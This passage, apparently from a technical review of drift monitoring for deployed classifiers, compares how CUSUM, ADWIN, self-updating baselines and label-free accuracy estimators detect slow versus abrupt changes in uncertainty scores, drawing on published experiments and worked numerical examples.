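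The logarithmic rule from the section on CUSUM therefore no longer applies. Suppose z has settled at 0.25 and operators cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years. With an allowance of k = 0.5, the detection delay grows from about 1,040 batches to 3,360, or 34 days. With k = 0.1, it grows only from about 200 batches to 275. Operators who want very few false alarms should therefore set the allowance below the smallest lasting rise they need to detect.

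Han and Tsung also tested the Cuscore, a chart that weights each observation by the expected pattern of the change. In one simulation, the mean jumped by one standard deviation and then faded towards a quarter of that. A Cuscore designed for this pattern detected the change in 69 steps on average, while a CUSUM with the same ARL0 of about 870 took 128. But a Cuscore designed for the wrong pattern, a change that grows to 1.25 standard deviations, took 160 steps, longer than the CUSUM.

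### How a moving reference hides the ramp

Slow drift adds up when it is measured against a fixed reference. On the tenth day of the ramp, the daily mean is about 3.2 standard errors above the healthy mean, and on the thirtieth it is almost 10 standard errors above.

Now suppose the operators compare each window of w batches with the window just before it. The centres of the two windows are w batches apart, so their mean z values differ by sw. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of √(2/w). In standard errors, the gap is

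sw / √(2/w) = s × w^1.5 / √2

With one-day windows, w is 100 and the gap is 0.24 standard errors. The gap is the same on day 3, day 30 and day 300 because the reference rises as fast as the recent data. A one-sided test at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about 8% of drifting days and 5% of healthy ones, so operators could hardly tell drifting days from healthy ones. An abrupt change of one standard deviation gives a gap of seven standard errors on its first full day.

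Longer windows help because the gap, measured in standard errors, grows with window length w as w^1.5. Reaching three standard errors takes two windows of about 545 batches each, so almost 11 days of drifting data have to arrive before both are full. Even three standard errors is too low a threshold for a test that runs after every batch for a year.

The windows can also be spaced apart. Comparing each day with the same day a week earlier increases the difference to about 1.6 standard errors, and comparing it with a day 30 days earlier increases the difference to seven. A moving reference can therefore detect slow drift if it lies far enough in the past, although it still misses drift that is too slow to show over that interval.

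### What ADWIN does during gradual change

ADWIN sets its window length automatically, which should help when nobody knows how fast a change will be. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) aimed to spare users from guessing a time scale.

When the mean score rises steadily, the slope determines how long ADWIN's window gets before it drops old scores. If the mean rises by b per input, the means of the older and newer parts of an n-input window differ by bn/2, wherever the split falls. ADWIN's alarm limit for that difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the difference reaches the limit at a window length proportional to b^(−2/3). ADWIN then drops its oldest scores, the window grows back, and the cycle repeats. If the drift is eight times slower, the window reaches four times the length before each drop.

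Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that the window tends to grow to this order of length when the mean changes by at most b per step. They also prove that the window's mean then stays within order b^(1/3) of the current mean, apart from logarithmic factors, so it follows slow drift closely. They need this result for algorithms that choose repeatedly among options whose rewards change, where the goal is an accurate current estimate.

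ADWIN can detect a slow drift, but its later alarms do not show how far the scores have moved in total. In the running example, the mean score rises by 0.00000005 per input. After 100 healthy days, and ignoring noise, ADWIN would first drop old data about 12 days into the ramp, not much later than the CUSUM with k = 0.5. As the drift continues, the ADWIN formula used earlier, with δ = 0.002, gives a window that settles at about 185,000 scores, or 18 to 19 days of traffic. The window's mean then stays about 0.0046 below the current mean, however far the scores have moved from their healthy level, so later alarms compare only recent scores with each other. Operators can track the total drift by recording the window's mean and comparing it with a fixed healthy value.

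Komiyama and colleagues also find a gap in the original proof of ADWIN's false-alarm limit. The proof treats the window length as fixed in advance, although the data determine it. Their own proof covers every possible window at once, but it needs a much stricter setting, δ = 1/T³ for a stream of T inputs. With T set to a year of traffic in the example, this setting and their simpler alarm limit would let the window grow to about 660,000 scores, or 66 days.

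### Baselines that update themselves

Some monitors keep a CUSUM but update its healthy mean after every batch, so that harmless changes do not cause endless alarms. A common rule is

Bₜ = (1 − η)Bₜ₋₁ + ηzₜ

where B is the baseline and η the weight of the latest batch. On a ramp, the baseline falls behind until it rises as fast as the data. It rises by η times the gap in each batch, so the gap settles at about s/η.

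With η = 0.005, the gap settles at 0.067 standard deviations. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8.65 that adds up the differences between z and this baseline would take roughly 130 days to raise an alarm, if we ignore the baseline's own noise. By then the mean score would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.165, and the new input type would make up more than 20% of traffic. Yet the same monitor would detect an abrupt change of one standard deviation only about two batches later than a monitor with a fixed baseline, so a test with only abrupt changes would not reveal the problem.

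A slower update reduces the masking. With η = 0.001, the gap settles at 0.33, after which alarms come about every four days. But the baseline then takes weeks to adapt to a harmless change, which defeats much of the purpose of updating it. A safer policy is to keep the original baseline as well and check how far the updated one has moved from it. Operators can then decide whether to accept the shift, instead of letting the update rule absorb it automatically.

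### Does slow drift leave more time to react?

A long delay may matter less when the change is slow, because less goes wrong before the alarm. To check this, we can count the predictions made on the new input type before the alarm. After the abrupt change, each batch contains five such inputs. On the ramp, the number per batch grows from zero, so the total after T batches is T²/1,200. The ramp figures below average this total over the random time of the alarm.

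| CUSUM settings | New-type inputs before the alarm, abrupt change | New-type inputs before the alarm, ramp |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 8.65 | 88 | 910 |
| k = 0.25, h = 15.7 | 110 | 500 |
| k = 0.1, h = 32 | 180 | 340 |

The objection is partly right. With k = 0.5, the ramp takes more than 50 times as long to detect as the abrupt change but exposes only about ten times as many inputs. With k = 0.1, it exposes about twice as many. The formula for the shortest delay gives a similar result for other slopes. If the delay is proportional to s^(−2/3), the number of exposed inputs is proportional to s^(−1/3), so that number only doubles when the drift is eight times slower. This holds only if the operators adapt the chart to the slope. With a self-updating baseline, the 130-day delay would expose more than 100,000 inputs.

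If the repair takes long enough, an abrupt change exposes more inputs than slow drift. When the chart with k = 0.5 detects the ramp, the new type makes up only about 1.7% of traffic, against 5% after the abrupt change. With a week-long repair, the abrupt change exposes about 3,600 inputs in total and the ramp about 2,500. The totals are equal when the repair takes roughly two and a half days, so slow drift is worse for a team that can switch to a backup model within an hour, but not for one that needs weeks to retrain.

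Slow drift also gives true labels time to arrive. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, labels for the sepsis model took 3 to 14 days to arrive, about as long as a CUSUM takes to detect this ramp. When labels arrive that quickly, checking accuracy directly could detect the drift at about the same time as the uncertainty scores, but it could not do so for loans that default months later.

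## What have experiments found about slow and abrupt change in model confidence?

In experiments, gradual changes take longer to detect than large abrupt ones, as the theory predicts, but a small abrupt change can take about as long as a gradual one. Ackerman and colleagues at IBM made an early direct comparison in 2020, using only a classifier's confidence.

### A digit the classifier had never seen

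The team trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits, leaving out one of the ten. The classifier could only answer with one of the other nine, so it misclassified every image of the missing digit. The monitor received the probability the classifier assigned to its predicted digit, which is 1 minus the uncertainty score in the running example.

Each run contained 2,000 of these confidences, in 100 batches of 20. The first 50 batches contained only familiar digits, and the missing digit appeared from batch 51 in one of eight ways:

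| Scenario | Share of the missing digit after batch 50 |
|---|---|
| Sudden, 25% | 25% in every batch |
| Sudden, 50% | 50% in every batch |
| Sudden, 100% | 100% in every batch |
| Temporary, 50% | 50% for 15 batches, then none |
| Temporary, 100% | 100% for 15 batches, then none |
| Gradual to 50% | Rises by 5 percentage points per batch to 50% |
| Gradual to 100% | Rises by 5 percentage points per batch to 100% |
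| Slowest | Rises by 5 percentage points every three batches, to 85% in batch 100 |

The team ran each scenario 50 times for each of eight missing digits, for a total of 400 runs per scenario. They excluded the digits 3 and 7 because of technical problems.

The main detector was the change-point model, which tests every possible split of the history. One version used Student's t-test, which compares means, and the other used the Cramér-von Mises test, which compares whole distributions. Any alarm in the first 50 batches counted as false. The Cramér-von Mises version raised a false alarm in close to the intended 5% of runs, and the t-test version in about 10%. The difference may be because the t-test assumes a bell curve, which confidences often don't follow.

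The paper describes the 5% as the risk of a false alarm at each new score, but a risk that high would produce one in practically every run. A 5% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 healthy scores corresponds to an ARL0 of about 20,000 scores. In the running example, a monitor with that ARL0 would still raise a false alarm about every two days if it checked every input.

For comparison, the team ran two t-tests with no correction for repeated testing. One compared each batch with the first batch, and the other tried every split between batches. Both had false-alarm rates far above 5%, and the second almost always raised an alarm before the missing digit appeared. Under a normal approximation, the first test raises a false alarm in roughly 60% of runs, because its 49 comparisons on healthy data all use the same 20 reference scores.

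### Speed and size both matter

In the paper's box plots of the delays, the change-point model was quickest when the missing digit suddenly made up 100% of the images and took longest in the gradual scenarios. With the Cramér-von Mises test, the middle half of the delays in the slowest scenario lay entirely above the middle half for the gradual rise to 100%. The slope in the slowest scenario is a third as steep, which should roughly double the delay according to the rule in the previous section.

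The sudden 25% scenario also had long delays, although the change was abrupt. The detector missed few changes overall, but it missed more in this scenario and in the temporary 50% one.

The size of the shift explains much of this. For small shifts, the evidence in a batch grows roughly with the square of the share of new inputs, so a batch with 25% new inputs provides about a sixteenth as much evidence as one with 100%. The gradual rise to 100% starts at 5% and reaches 25% in its fifth batch. By the eighth batch, it has provided about as much total evidence as the sudden 25% change. A detector that needs more evidence than that would detect the gradual change first.

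Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, separately studied how the size of a change affects its detection. They mixed increasing shares of unfamiliar data into simulated production data and compared the model's confidences with a healthy baseline. They ran at least 50 repetitions for each share and counted the share as detectable if at least half of them raised an alarm. In one example, which used photographs of cats as the unfamiliar data, the change became detectable at 7%. At 4%, the distribution of confidences had hardly changed. The smallest detectable share also depends on how many scores each test uses.

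Both IBM studies found that confidence can rise when unfamiliar data arrive. In the digit experiment, the classifier was sometimes more confident about the digit left out of its training data than about the digits it was trained on. The one-sided charts described earlier would miss such a rise.

The digit experiment also tested whether the monitor could show people what had changed. In this version, the alarm sounded only once at least one recent confidence was unusual compared with the earlier ones, which delayed alarms somewhat. The monitor then showed up to ten of the corresponding images. In many cases, the missing digit made up at least 60% of these images on average, and its share was highest after a sudden change to 100%. Slow drift may therefore also be harder to diagnose after an alarm.

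Even the slowest scenario changed quickly compared with a deployed system. The missing digit's share rose by 5 percentage points every 60 images. The ramp in the running example takes 300,000 inputs to rise by the same amount, which is 5,000 times as many. The images were also drawn at random from a fixed collection, so there were no daily cycles or bursts of similar inputs. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of the scenarios, but operators can't use its delays to predict the delays in their own systems.

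### A penalty that depends on the amount of drift

Ackerman and colleagues also scored the detectors with a loss function that penalises a delay less when few images of the missing digit have arrived. With the sign reversed, a false alarm costs 1,000 points and a change that the detector never finds costs 250. If the alarm sounds in the nth batch after the change begins, the penalty is

250 × [1 − 1 / ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + pᵢ)^((n − i)/n)]

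where pᵢ is the missing digit's share of the ith batch. An alarm in the first batch costs nothing. After that, the penalty grows with the delay, and it grows faster when the missing digit is more common. The formula gives these penalties:

| Scenario | Alarm in 5th batch | Alarm in 10th batch | Alarm in 20th batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, 100% | 188 | 239 | 250 |
| Sudden, 50% | 139 | 210 | 245 |
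| Sudden, 25% | 90 | 158 | 220 |
| Gradual to 100% | 43 | 131 | 234 |
| Slowest | 25 | 73 | 173 |

This seems fair for short delays, because every image of the missing digit is an error and similar numbers of errors lead to similar penalties. For example, an alarm in the fourth batch of the sudden 25% scenario comes after 20 such images and receives a 71-point penalty. In the slowest scenario, an alarm in the tenth batch comes after 22 such images and receives a 73-point penalty.

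For longer delays, the formula becomes misleading because the penalty can't exceed 250, so a delay that causes more errors can add fewer points. If the alarm comes in the eleventh batch instead of the eighth, the three extra batches add 60 errors but only 14 points in the sudden 100% scenario. In the slowest scenario, they add 11 errors and 31 points.

The scenario can change which detector looks better. The paper compares a detector that has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a delay of seven batches with one that has a 3% chance and a delay of ten. If each detector's delay is the same in every run, the expected penalties in the slowest scenario are about 100 and 111, so the faster detector has the lower penalty. In the sudden 100% scenario, they are about 267 and 265, so the slower detector's penalty is slightly lower, even though every prediction is wrong while it waits.

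The result also depends on the penalty for a false alarm, which here is four times the penalty for a missed change. Ackerman and colleagues illustrated an earlier version of the loss, in their study of a network's internal features, with a false-alarm penalty only twice as large as that for a missed change. With that ratio, the faster detector scores better in both scenarios. Operators comparing detectors would do better to count the affected predictions directly, as in the previous section, and to base the false-alarm penalty on the cost of investigating one.

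### Radio interference and labeled errors

Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, simulated a radio link to compare abrupt and gradual changes over longer streams, though they monitored interference rather than a classifier's confidence. They sorted interference strength into 15 levels and tracked how it moved between them. Their detector, a form of CUSUM, processes the stream in blocks of 15 samples. It adds 1 to a running sum if the pattern of the last 300 samples fits a block better than the healthy pattern does, and subtracts 1 if it fits worse. When the sum reaches 10, a second test must confirm the change.

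The team simulated 100 runs of 20,000 samples for each scenario. When interference changed abruptly, because transmitters joined or left or all tripled in strength, the median delay was 200 to 370 samples. When their strength tripled gradually over 5,000 samples, the delay was four to nine times as long, at roughly 1,500 to 1,850 samples, or about a third of the way through the increase.

Two scenarios, one with a single abrupt change and one that switched back and forth, changed how often the transmitters were active but not how strong they were. Their median delays were about as long as the ramp's, and the detector missed the change in 22% and 26% of runs. These changes hardly altered how often each level occurred, so starting abruptly did not make them easy to detect, as with the sudden 25% scenario in the digit experiment.

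Even these detection rates may be too high. When nothing changed, the detector raised about five false alarms per run, or roughly one every 4,000 samples. If false alarms were equally likely at any time, about 92% of runs would have at least one in the 10,000 samples after a change, even if the detector missed the change. An alarm within 370 samples is much less likely to be a coincidence, since only about 9% of runs would have a false alarm that soon.

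The team also tried a Page-Hinkley test on the means of 100-sample blocks, which are similar to the batches in the running example. On one abrupt change, the test had an average delay of 572 samples, compared with 462 for the main detector. When applied to single samples, the Page-Hinkley test raised about ten times too many alarms because neighbouring samples were correlated.

Ross and colleagues apply an EWMA to a classifier's errors rather than its confidence, so the chart needs the correct label for every prediction. They designed it for abrupt changes and tested gradual drift only briefly.

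Two features of the chart affect how it handles slow drift. Its baseline is the average error rate since monitoring began. If the error rate rises by b per input after n healthy inputs, then u inputs later this baseline has risen by

b × u² / [2(n + u)]

which is always less than half of the true rise, bu. The baseline can therefore hide at most half of a steady drift. A baseline that gives recent data a fixed weight can hide nearly all of it, as the previous section showed.

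The chart also has a short memory, because it gives the latest error or correct answer a weight of 20%. For a classifier with a 10% error rate and an ARL0 of 400 inputs, the published formula puts the alarm limit at a weighted error rate of about 44%. Starting from its normal level, the weighted error rate passes this limit after three errors in a row. The chart therefore responds mainly to short bursts of errors, and a slow rise in the error rate only makes alarms more frequent.

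Anyone reusing the formulas should recompute the limits by simulation. At the same error rate, the published formula for an ARL0 of 1,000 gives a lower limit than the formula for an ARL0 of 100, but a larger ARL0 means rarer false alarms, which require a higher limit.

### Two classifiers carried forward in time

In the experiments above, the researchers decided when and how the data changed. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* followed the Telegram and Reddit classifiers mentioned earlier as real data changed. One predicted which posts in Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine would be forwarded most, and the other predicted which Reddit posts about climate would attract the most engagement. Each learned from 4,000 posts from the first period only. The table gives the mean uncertainty score and the error rate for every period:

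| Telegram, 2026 | Mean score | Error rate | Reddit | Mean score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

A chart with January as its fixed reference would probably have raised an alarm on the Telegram data in February. The paper doesn't report the scores' standard deviation, but with two classes the scores must lie between 0 and 0.5. If they were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 0.144, and that of the mean of a batch of 100 independent scores would be 0.0144. February's rise of 0.020 would then be 1.4 standard deviations, which a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8.65 detects in about ten batches. Posts about the same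 event are not independent, so a real chart would need a higher threshold and more time.

Results from the first period may make the change look larger than it was. The Telegram classifier's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points from January to February when it was trained on 300 posts, but by 10.4 points when it was trained on 4,000. The Reddit results follow the same pattern. This may be because the test data for the first period included some of the training posts, which would make that period's error rate and mean score too low.

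Starting from February avoids this problem. The error rate still rose from 0.240 to 0.346 by May, while the mean score rose only from 0.232 to 0.242. Under the same assumptions as before, a CUSUM with February as its reference would probably have detected March's rise of 0.015 in about 17 batches, so the alarm does not depend on the doubtful first period.

Between March and May, the score fell by 0.005 while the error rate rose by another 7.1 percentage points. A chart that compared each month with the previous one would have had no increase to detect in April or May. With a fixed reference, the alarm would probably have continued, but the score would have made it look as if the situation had stabilised when it had not.

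On Reddit, the score and the error rate both levelled off from 2022 to 2023, with the score staying at 0.268 and the error rate rising by only 0.6 points. The paper reports a rank correlation between score and error of 0.90 for Reddit and 0.60 for Telegram, where 1 means both rank the periods in the same order. With only five periods, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.60 about 17% of the time, so the Telegram result is weak evidence that the score tracks the error.

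The paper also describes a separate classifier trained to distinguish each month's Telegram posts from January's. March was the easiest month to distinguish, and April and May were progressively harder, even as the original classifier made more mistakes. Comparing the posts themselves therefore would not have revealed the later errors either.

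## Does an alarm mean that the model has become less accurate?

An alarm on uncertainty scores is evidence that the scores have changed, but this alone does not show that the model has become less accurate. To conclude that, operators must also assume that the inputs have changed and that the model makes more mistakes on the new inputs than on the old ones.

A lasting change in a fixed model's uncertainty scores usually means that its inputs have changed, because the model computes the scores from the inputs. It is much weaker evidence that the model has become less accurate, because only some changes in the inputs harm the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on single input features can be too sensitive, because they ignore how well the model performs.

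### How scores and accuracy can part ways

When the score is 1 minus the top-class probability, the error rate has two parts:

error rate = mean score + overconfidence gap

The gap is the difference between how often the model is wrong and how often its probabilities imply it should be. A monitor without labels measures the mean score but not the gap, so it can track the error rate only while the gap stays the same.

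An example classifier sorts payments into genuine and fraudulent. On healthy traffic, its mean score is 0.10 and its error rate is 10%, so the gap is zero. The table shows three changes, each affecting 5% of payments.

| Change | Mean score | Error rate | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 10% | 0 |
| New payments, model unsure but usually right | 0.115 | 10% | −1.5 points |
| Same payments, labels reversed | 0.100 | 14% | +4 points |
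| New payments, model confident but usually wrong | 0.096 | 14% | +4.4 points |

In the first case, customers in a new country start using the service. The model gives their payments a score of 0.40 but still gets 90% of them right. A CUSUM that averages one false alarm a year sounds after about 18 batches, although accuracy has not changed.

In the second case, the bank starts to count a certain kind of disputed payment as fraud. The payments themselves look the same as before, so the model's scores do not change. But its error rate on these payments rises from 10% to 90%, because with only two classes, reversing the labels swaps the right and wrong answers.

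The third case is a new scam whose payments look more genuine than most genuine payments. The model gives them a score of 0.02 and misclassifies 90% of them. The mean score falls slightly, so a chart that detects only increases would not raise an alarm. A matching chart for decreases would take more than eight days on average to raise one. An out-of-distribution score might do better because these inputs are new, but only if the model's internal representation separates them from ordinary payments.

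Real data can look like a mixture of these cases. On the Telegram posts described earlier, the gap accounted for most of the rise in errors. Some software nevertheless converts confidence directly into an estimate of accuracy. Solozobov discusses one such method, confidence-based performance estimation, which the open-source tool NannyML provides. The method works only if the model's probabilities stay correct, and it typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and labels changes. After the bank's change of definition, it would still estimate accuracy at 90% when the true figure was 86%.

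### Why a change in labels alone is invisible

Suppose two streams contain exactly the same inputs, but in one of them the correct labels have changed. The model gives both streams the same scores. A monitor that receives only inputs and scores therefore receives the same data from both, and for every time t

P(alarm by t | labels changed) = P(alarm by t | nothing changed)

If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in a year when the labels change. Collecting more data does not help. Neither does adding a second model trained on the old labels, because it also computes its output from the inputs.

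In practice, few changes leave the inputs entirely unchanged. Criminals who change their methods may also change the amounts or timing of their payments, which changes the inputs. Solozobov tested a combination of label-free measures on about 590,000 card transactions. The combination detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, including mixed changes, but none that left the inputs unchanged. To detect those, a monitor needs some information about outcomes, such as customer complaints or corrections by staff.

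### A second model that looks for errors

Amoukou and colleagues try to detect only harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the model's error by more than a chosen tolerance. They start from the running-risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs labels, and replace the missing labels in five steps:

1. Train a second model on labeled data to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input.
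2. Choose a cut-off for the true error, above which an error counts as high.
3. Choose a cut-off for the predicted error, above which an input gets a flag.
4. After release, track the share of inputs with a flag.
5. Use a confidence sequence to raise an alarm when that share implies too many high errors.

The second model can be poor at predicting the size of an error as long as it ranks inputs roughly in the right order. In tests on four data sets, its predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. The method chooses the two cut-offs by trying a grid of pairs on labeled data. Among the pairs for which fewer than 20% of the flags are false, it picks the one that flags the largest share of the high errors.

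Suppose that 10% of the labeled examples have high errors, and that the second model flags 9% of all examples. Of these 9 percentage points, 7.5 are high errors and 1.5 are false flags. After release, the method uses the inequality

share of high errors ≥ flagged share now − share of false flags before release

If 14% of live inputs are flagged, at least 12.5% of all live inputs should have high errors. An alarm sounds when this lower limit, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original high-error share of 10% plus the tolerance. Even with no tolerance and unlimited data, the flagged share would have to rise from 9% to more than 11.5% before an alarm could sound.

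To gain sensitivity, Amoukou and colleagues propose a second version, which compares the limit with the 7.5% of examples that had both a flag and a high error. Since 7.5 + 1.5 = 9, this version raises an alarm when the flagged share rises above its original 9%, again with allowances for tolerance and chance. It is the share-above-a-cut-off test described earlier, with a cut-off chosen to pick out errors. It can also raise an alarm when the total number of errors is steady, if more of them fall among the flagged inputs and fewer among the rest. As in the labeled test, the shares are averages since monitoring began, so a long healthy history slows detection.

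### When false flags become more common

The inequality holds only if false flags do not become more common after release. The payments from the new country break this assumption. Suppose the second model flags all of them, although the first model gets 90% of them right. The flagged share rises to

0.95 × 9% + 5% = 13.55%

and the method concludes that at least 12% of inputs have high errors. The true figure is still 10%. False flags have risen from 1.5% to 5.9% of traffic, and nothing in the unlabeled data reveals it.

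Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against labels they had held back and found it true only about half the time. When it failed, false flags usually exceeded their original share by less than one percentage point. They argue that such a small excess has little effect, but that depends on the margins in the test. The confidence sequence narrows as data arrive, so if the test has no tolerance, a lasting excess of one point will eventually cause a false alarm unless the allowance for error in the labeled data covers it. With 1,000 labeled examples, the standard allowance at 95% confidence is about 4 points, which would cover the excess but also hide small real increases in error.

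In the largest experiment, the team trained models on data with most examples of a subgroup removed, then gradually brought that subgroup back, producing 7,273 simulated shifts. With true labels, the second version of the test classified 2,971 of them as harmful. Without labels, it detected 83% of the harmful shifts on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which puts the second model's predicted errors directly into the labeled test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because each method was measured against its own labeled version, and the simpler method's labeled version classified only 1,218 shifts as harmful.

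A second experiment used census data, with real differences between US states and years as the shifts. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the test detected 48% of the harmful shifts. The shift began at observation 3,300, and the alarm came, on average, at observation 3,727.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Some systems update the model during use, a practice called test-time adaptation. One method, TENT, adjusts the model after each batch of unlabeled inputs to lower the entropy of its predictions. This can keep a model accurate on noisy images, but it also lowers the uncertainty scores, so a fixed alarm threshold on those scores soon becomes unreliable.

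In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) adapt the running-risk test to this setting. They don't need a second model because they flag an input when 1 minus its top-class probability exceeds a cut-off. After every update, they run the new model on the same 1,000 labeled examples from before release and choose the cut-off that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

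They also weaken the assumption about false flags, which may now become more common as long as errors without a flag make up for the increase:

false flags now ≤ false flags before release + unflagged errors now

When each prediction is either right or wrong, this is the same as assuming that the lower limit on the error rate is correct. It is the weakest assumption that could work, but it is no easier to check than the error rate itself. In the new-country example, unflagged errors make up about 2.4% of traffic, so the assumption allows false flags to rise to 3.9%. They rise to 5.9%, so the weaker assumption fails too.

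Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires labels from the live stream. Their experiments had these labels, and the assumption held nearly everywhere after a short initial period. In a test on photographs with steadily stronger noise, they set the tolerance at a 5-percentage-point rise in the error rate. The limit computed without labels stayed close to the one computed with labels, and its alarm came soon after the one that used labels. Averaging the scores as if they were errors missed the breach in all but one comparison. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed when the monitored quantity was the plain error rate. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor also raised no alarm on satellite images whose error rate rose slowly but stayed within the tolerance.

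Adaptation can ruin a model. With a very high learning rate, TENT made the classifier assign every image to the same class. The monitor detected this soon afterwards, even though it relies on the failing model's own scores. Recalibration on the labeled examples probably made this possible, since a collapsed model gets most of those wrong too.

The results are less encouraging for the fixed classifier in the running example. On the most severely corrupted photographs, the assumption failed throughout the stream for a model that did not adapt, because its cut-off never changed. Uncertainty also worked poorly with methods that adapt only the last layer, because they initially gave different images nearly equal scores. As a result, the monitor missed severe shifts, and the distance to the nearest class centre worked better than uncertainty.

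### Following gradual change back to old labels

Another approach estimates accuracy directly by carrying the old labels forward. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) does this for gradual shifts. At each step, the method uses optimal transport to match the new inputs to the previous step's inputs, which makes the total distance between matched inputs as small as possible. It then chains these matches to link every new input to labeled examples from before release.

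For example, a payment today might trace back to three labeled payments with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the first two were genuine and the third was fraudulent. The method gives today's payment an 80% chance of being genuine. If the model classifies it as genuine, that prediction counts as 0.8 of a correct one. The estimated accuracy is the average of these values over all payments.

This works if nearby inputs in consecutive steps have similar labels. Formally, the difference between their label distributions must be at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. If inputs move by an average distance of at most εᵢ in step i, the error in the estimated accuracy is at most

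Σᵢ Lᵢεᵢ

so the limit grows with every step. If each day added 0.2 percentage points, it would reach 6 points after a month and 73 after a year, when it would say almost nothing.

The assumption also rules out the invisible change, because two identical inputs are at distance zero and so must have the same label distribution from one step to the next. The method can, however, follow a class whose inputs change over time. If fraudulent payments gradually come to resemble past genuine ones, the chain of matches carries the fraud label along with them, even though the model's confidence may not change.

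Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify the sex of students in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 and tested it on portraits up to 2013. Accuracy was nearly constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and had partly recovered by 1996. They suggest that accuracy dropped because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's hairstyles around 1930. Four estimates based on the model's confidence missed the drop, and only the chained estimate followed it.

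Since errors accumulate along the chain, the method also measures its own uncertainty as a standard deviation, which is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for today's payment in the example. When the average standard deviation over all inputs exceeds 0.1, the method requests true labels for the inputs with the highest values, whose linked examples disagree most. These inputs are harder than average, so operators should not use their error rate as an estimate for the whole stream.

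In one test, two interlocking crescents of points rotated by 2 degrees a step for 100 steps. For a small neural network, confidence-based estimates of accuracy were wrong by 35 to 38 percentage points on average. The chained estimate was wrong by 10 points without labels and by about 2 with them. The method requested labels at 10 of the 100 steps, each time for half of that step's inputs. Choosing inputs at random gave similar accuracy but needed labels at 23 steps. On photographs with various distortions, the chained estimate without labels was only slightly more accurate than the best confidence-based method, with an average error of 5.4 points against 6.6.

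Labeling on request does not catch invisible changes. When the bank redefines fraud, the linked examples agree as well as before, so nothing prompts a request for labels.

### Can a detector ignore harmless drift?

Several papers claim that their detectors raise an alarm for harmful changes and ignore harmless ones, without using labels. *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy and Low False Positives Rate* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2023) uses a decision tree to divide the training data into regions that each contain mostly one class. Its detector, RDD, compares the variance of every feature in each region before and after release, and raises an alarm when enough regions have changed. The idea is that a harmful change should disturb these regions more than a harmless one.

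In an experiment on 13 data sets, researchers corrupted either the 25% of features that matter least for the prediction or the 25% that matter most. When they added noise to the unimportant features, ADWIN and the KS test raised an alarm in every run. RDD raised none on ten of the data sets and only a few on the other three.

However, RDD also raised no alarm during some very harmful changes. On one data set, corrupting the important features reduced accuracy from 85% to below 50%, and RDD did not raise an alarm in any run. On another, accuracy fell from 100% to 31%, again with no alarm. The paper's definition of harmless is also loose. A change counts as harmless if it reduces accuracy by no more than the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on fresh healthy data. If a model has 100% accuracy in training and 85% on fresh data, it can lose another 15 points and the change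 still counts as harmless. RDD was therefore scored as correct for raising no alarm when accuracy fell from 85% to 72%.

Nguyen and colleagues' detector, D3M, uses a network whose last layer represents many plausible versions of the classifier. It measures how strongly the most deviant version disagrees with the average prediction. If disagreement on new inputs is unusually high, the data from when the model worked well no longer determine the answer, and the model's predictions may be guesses. The researchers applied D3M to a hospital model that predicts death within 14 days. Patient data changed after 2018 with little or no loss of accuracy, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model trained on adults up to age 52 was applied to older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

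The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed. Under that assumption, if accuracy falls, some classifier that fits the old data equally well must disagree more with the deployed model on the new data. The paper's proof of the converse, that more disagreement implies lost accuracy, requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between old and new inputs, and ε is a small error rate. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. No real shift can meet the condition, so the proof doesn't show that an alarm means lost accuracy. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a new region. It still labels all of them correctly, but other classifiers that fit the old data disagree there, which causes a false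 alarm.

No such detector can tell a harmless change from a harmful one when both produce the same inputs and scores. In the new-country example, the model gets 90% of the new payments right, so the change is harmless. If the same payments had the same scores but different labels, the model could be wrong on 90% of them, and the change would be harmful. A monitor without labels would receive identical data in both cases and have to react in the same way. A detector can report one kind of change and ignore another only when the two look different in the inputs, and it then relies on an assumption about which kind is harmful.

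Hinder and colleagues reach a similar view from drift theory. They call the link between a model's loss and a change in the relation between inputs and labels "rather vague", because it depends on the type of model and the exact setting. RDD's results fit this view. Every change in its experiments altered the input features, and the harm came from changes to the features that had already mattered.

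### What operators can conclude

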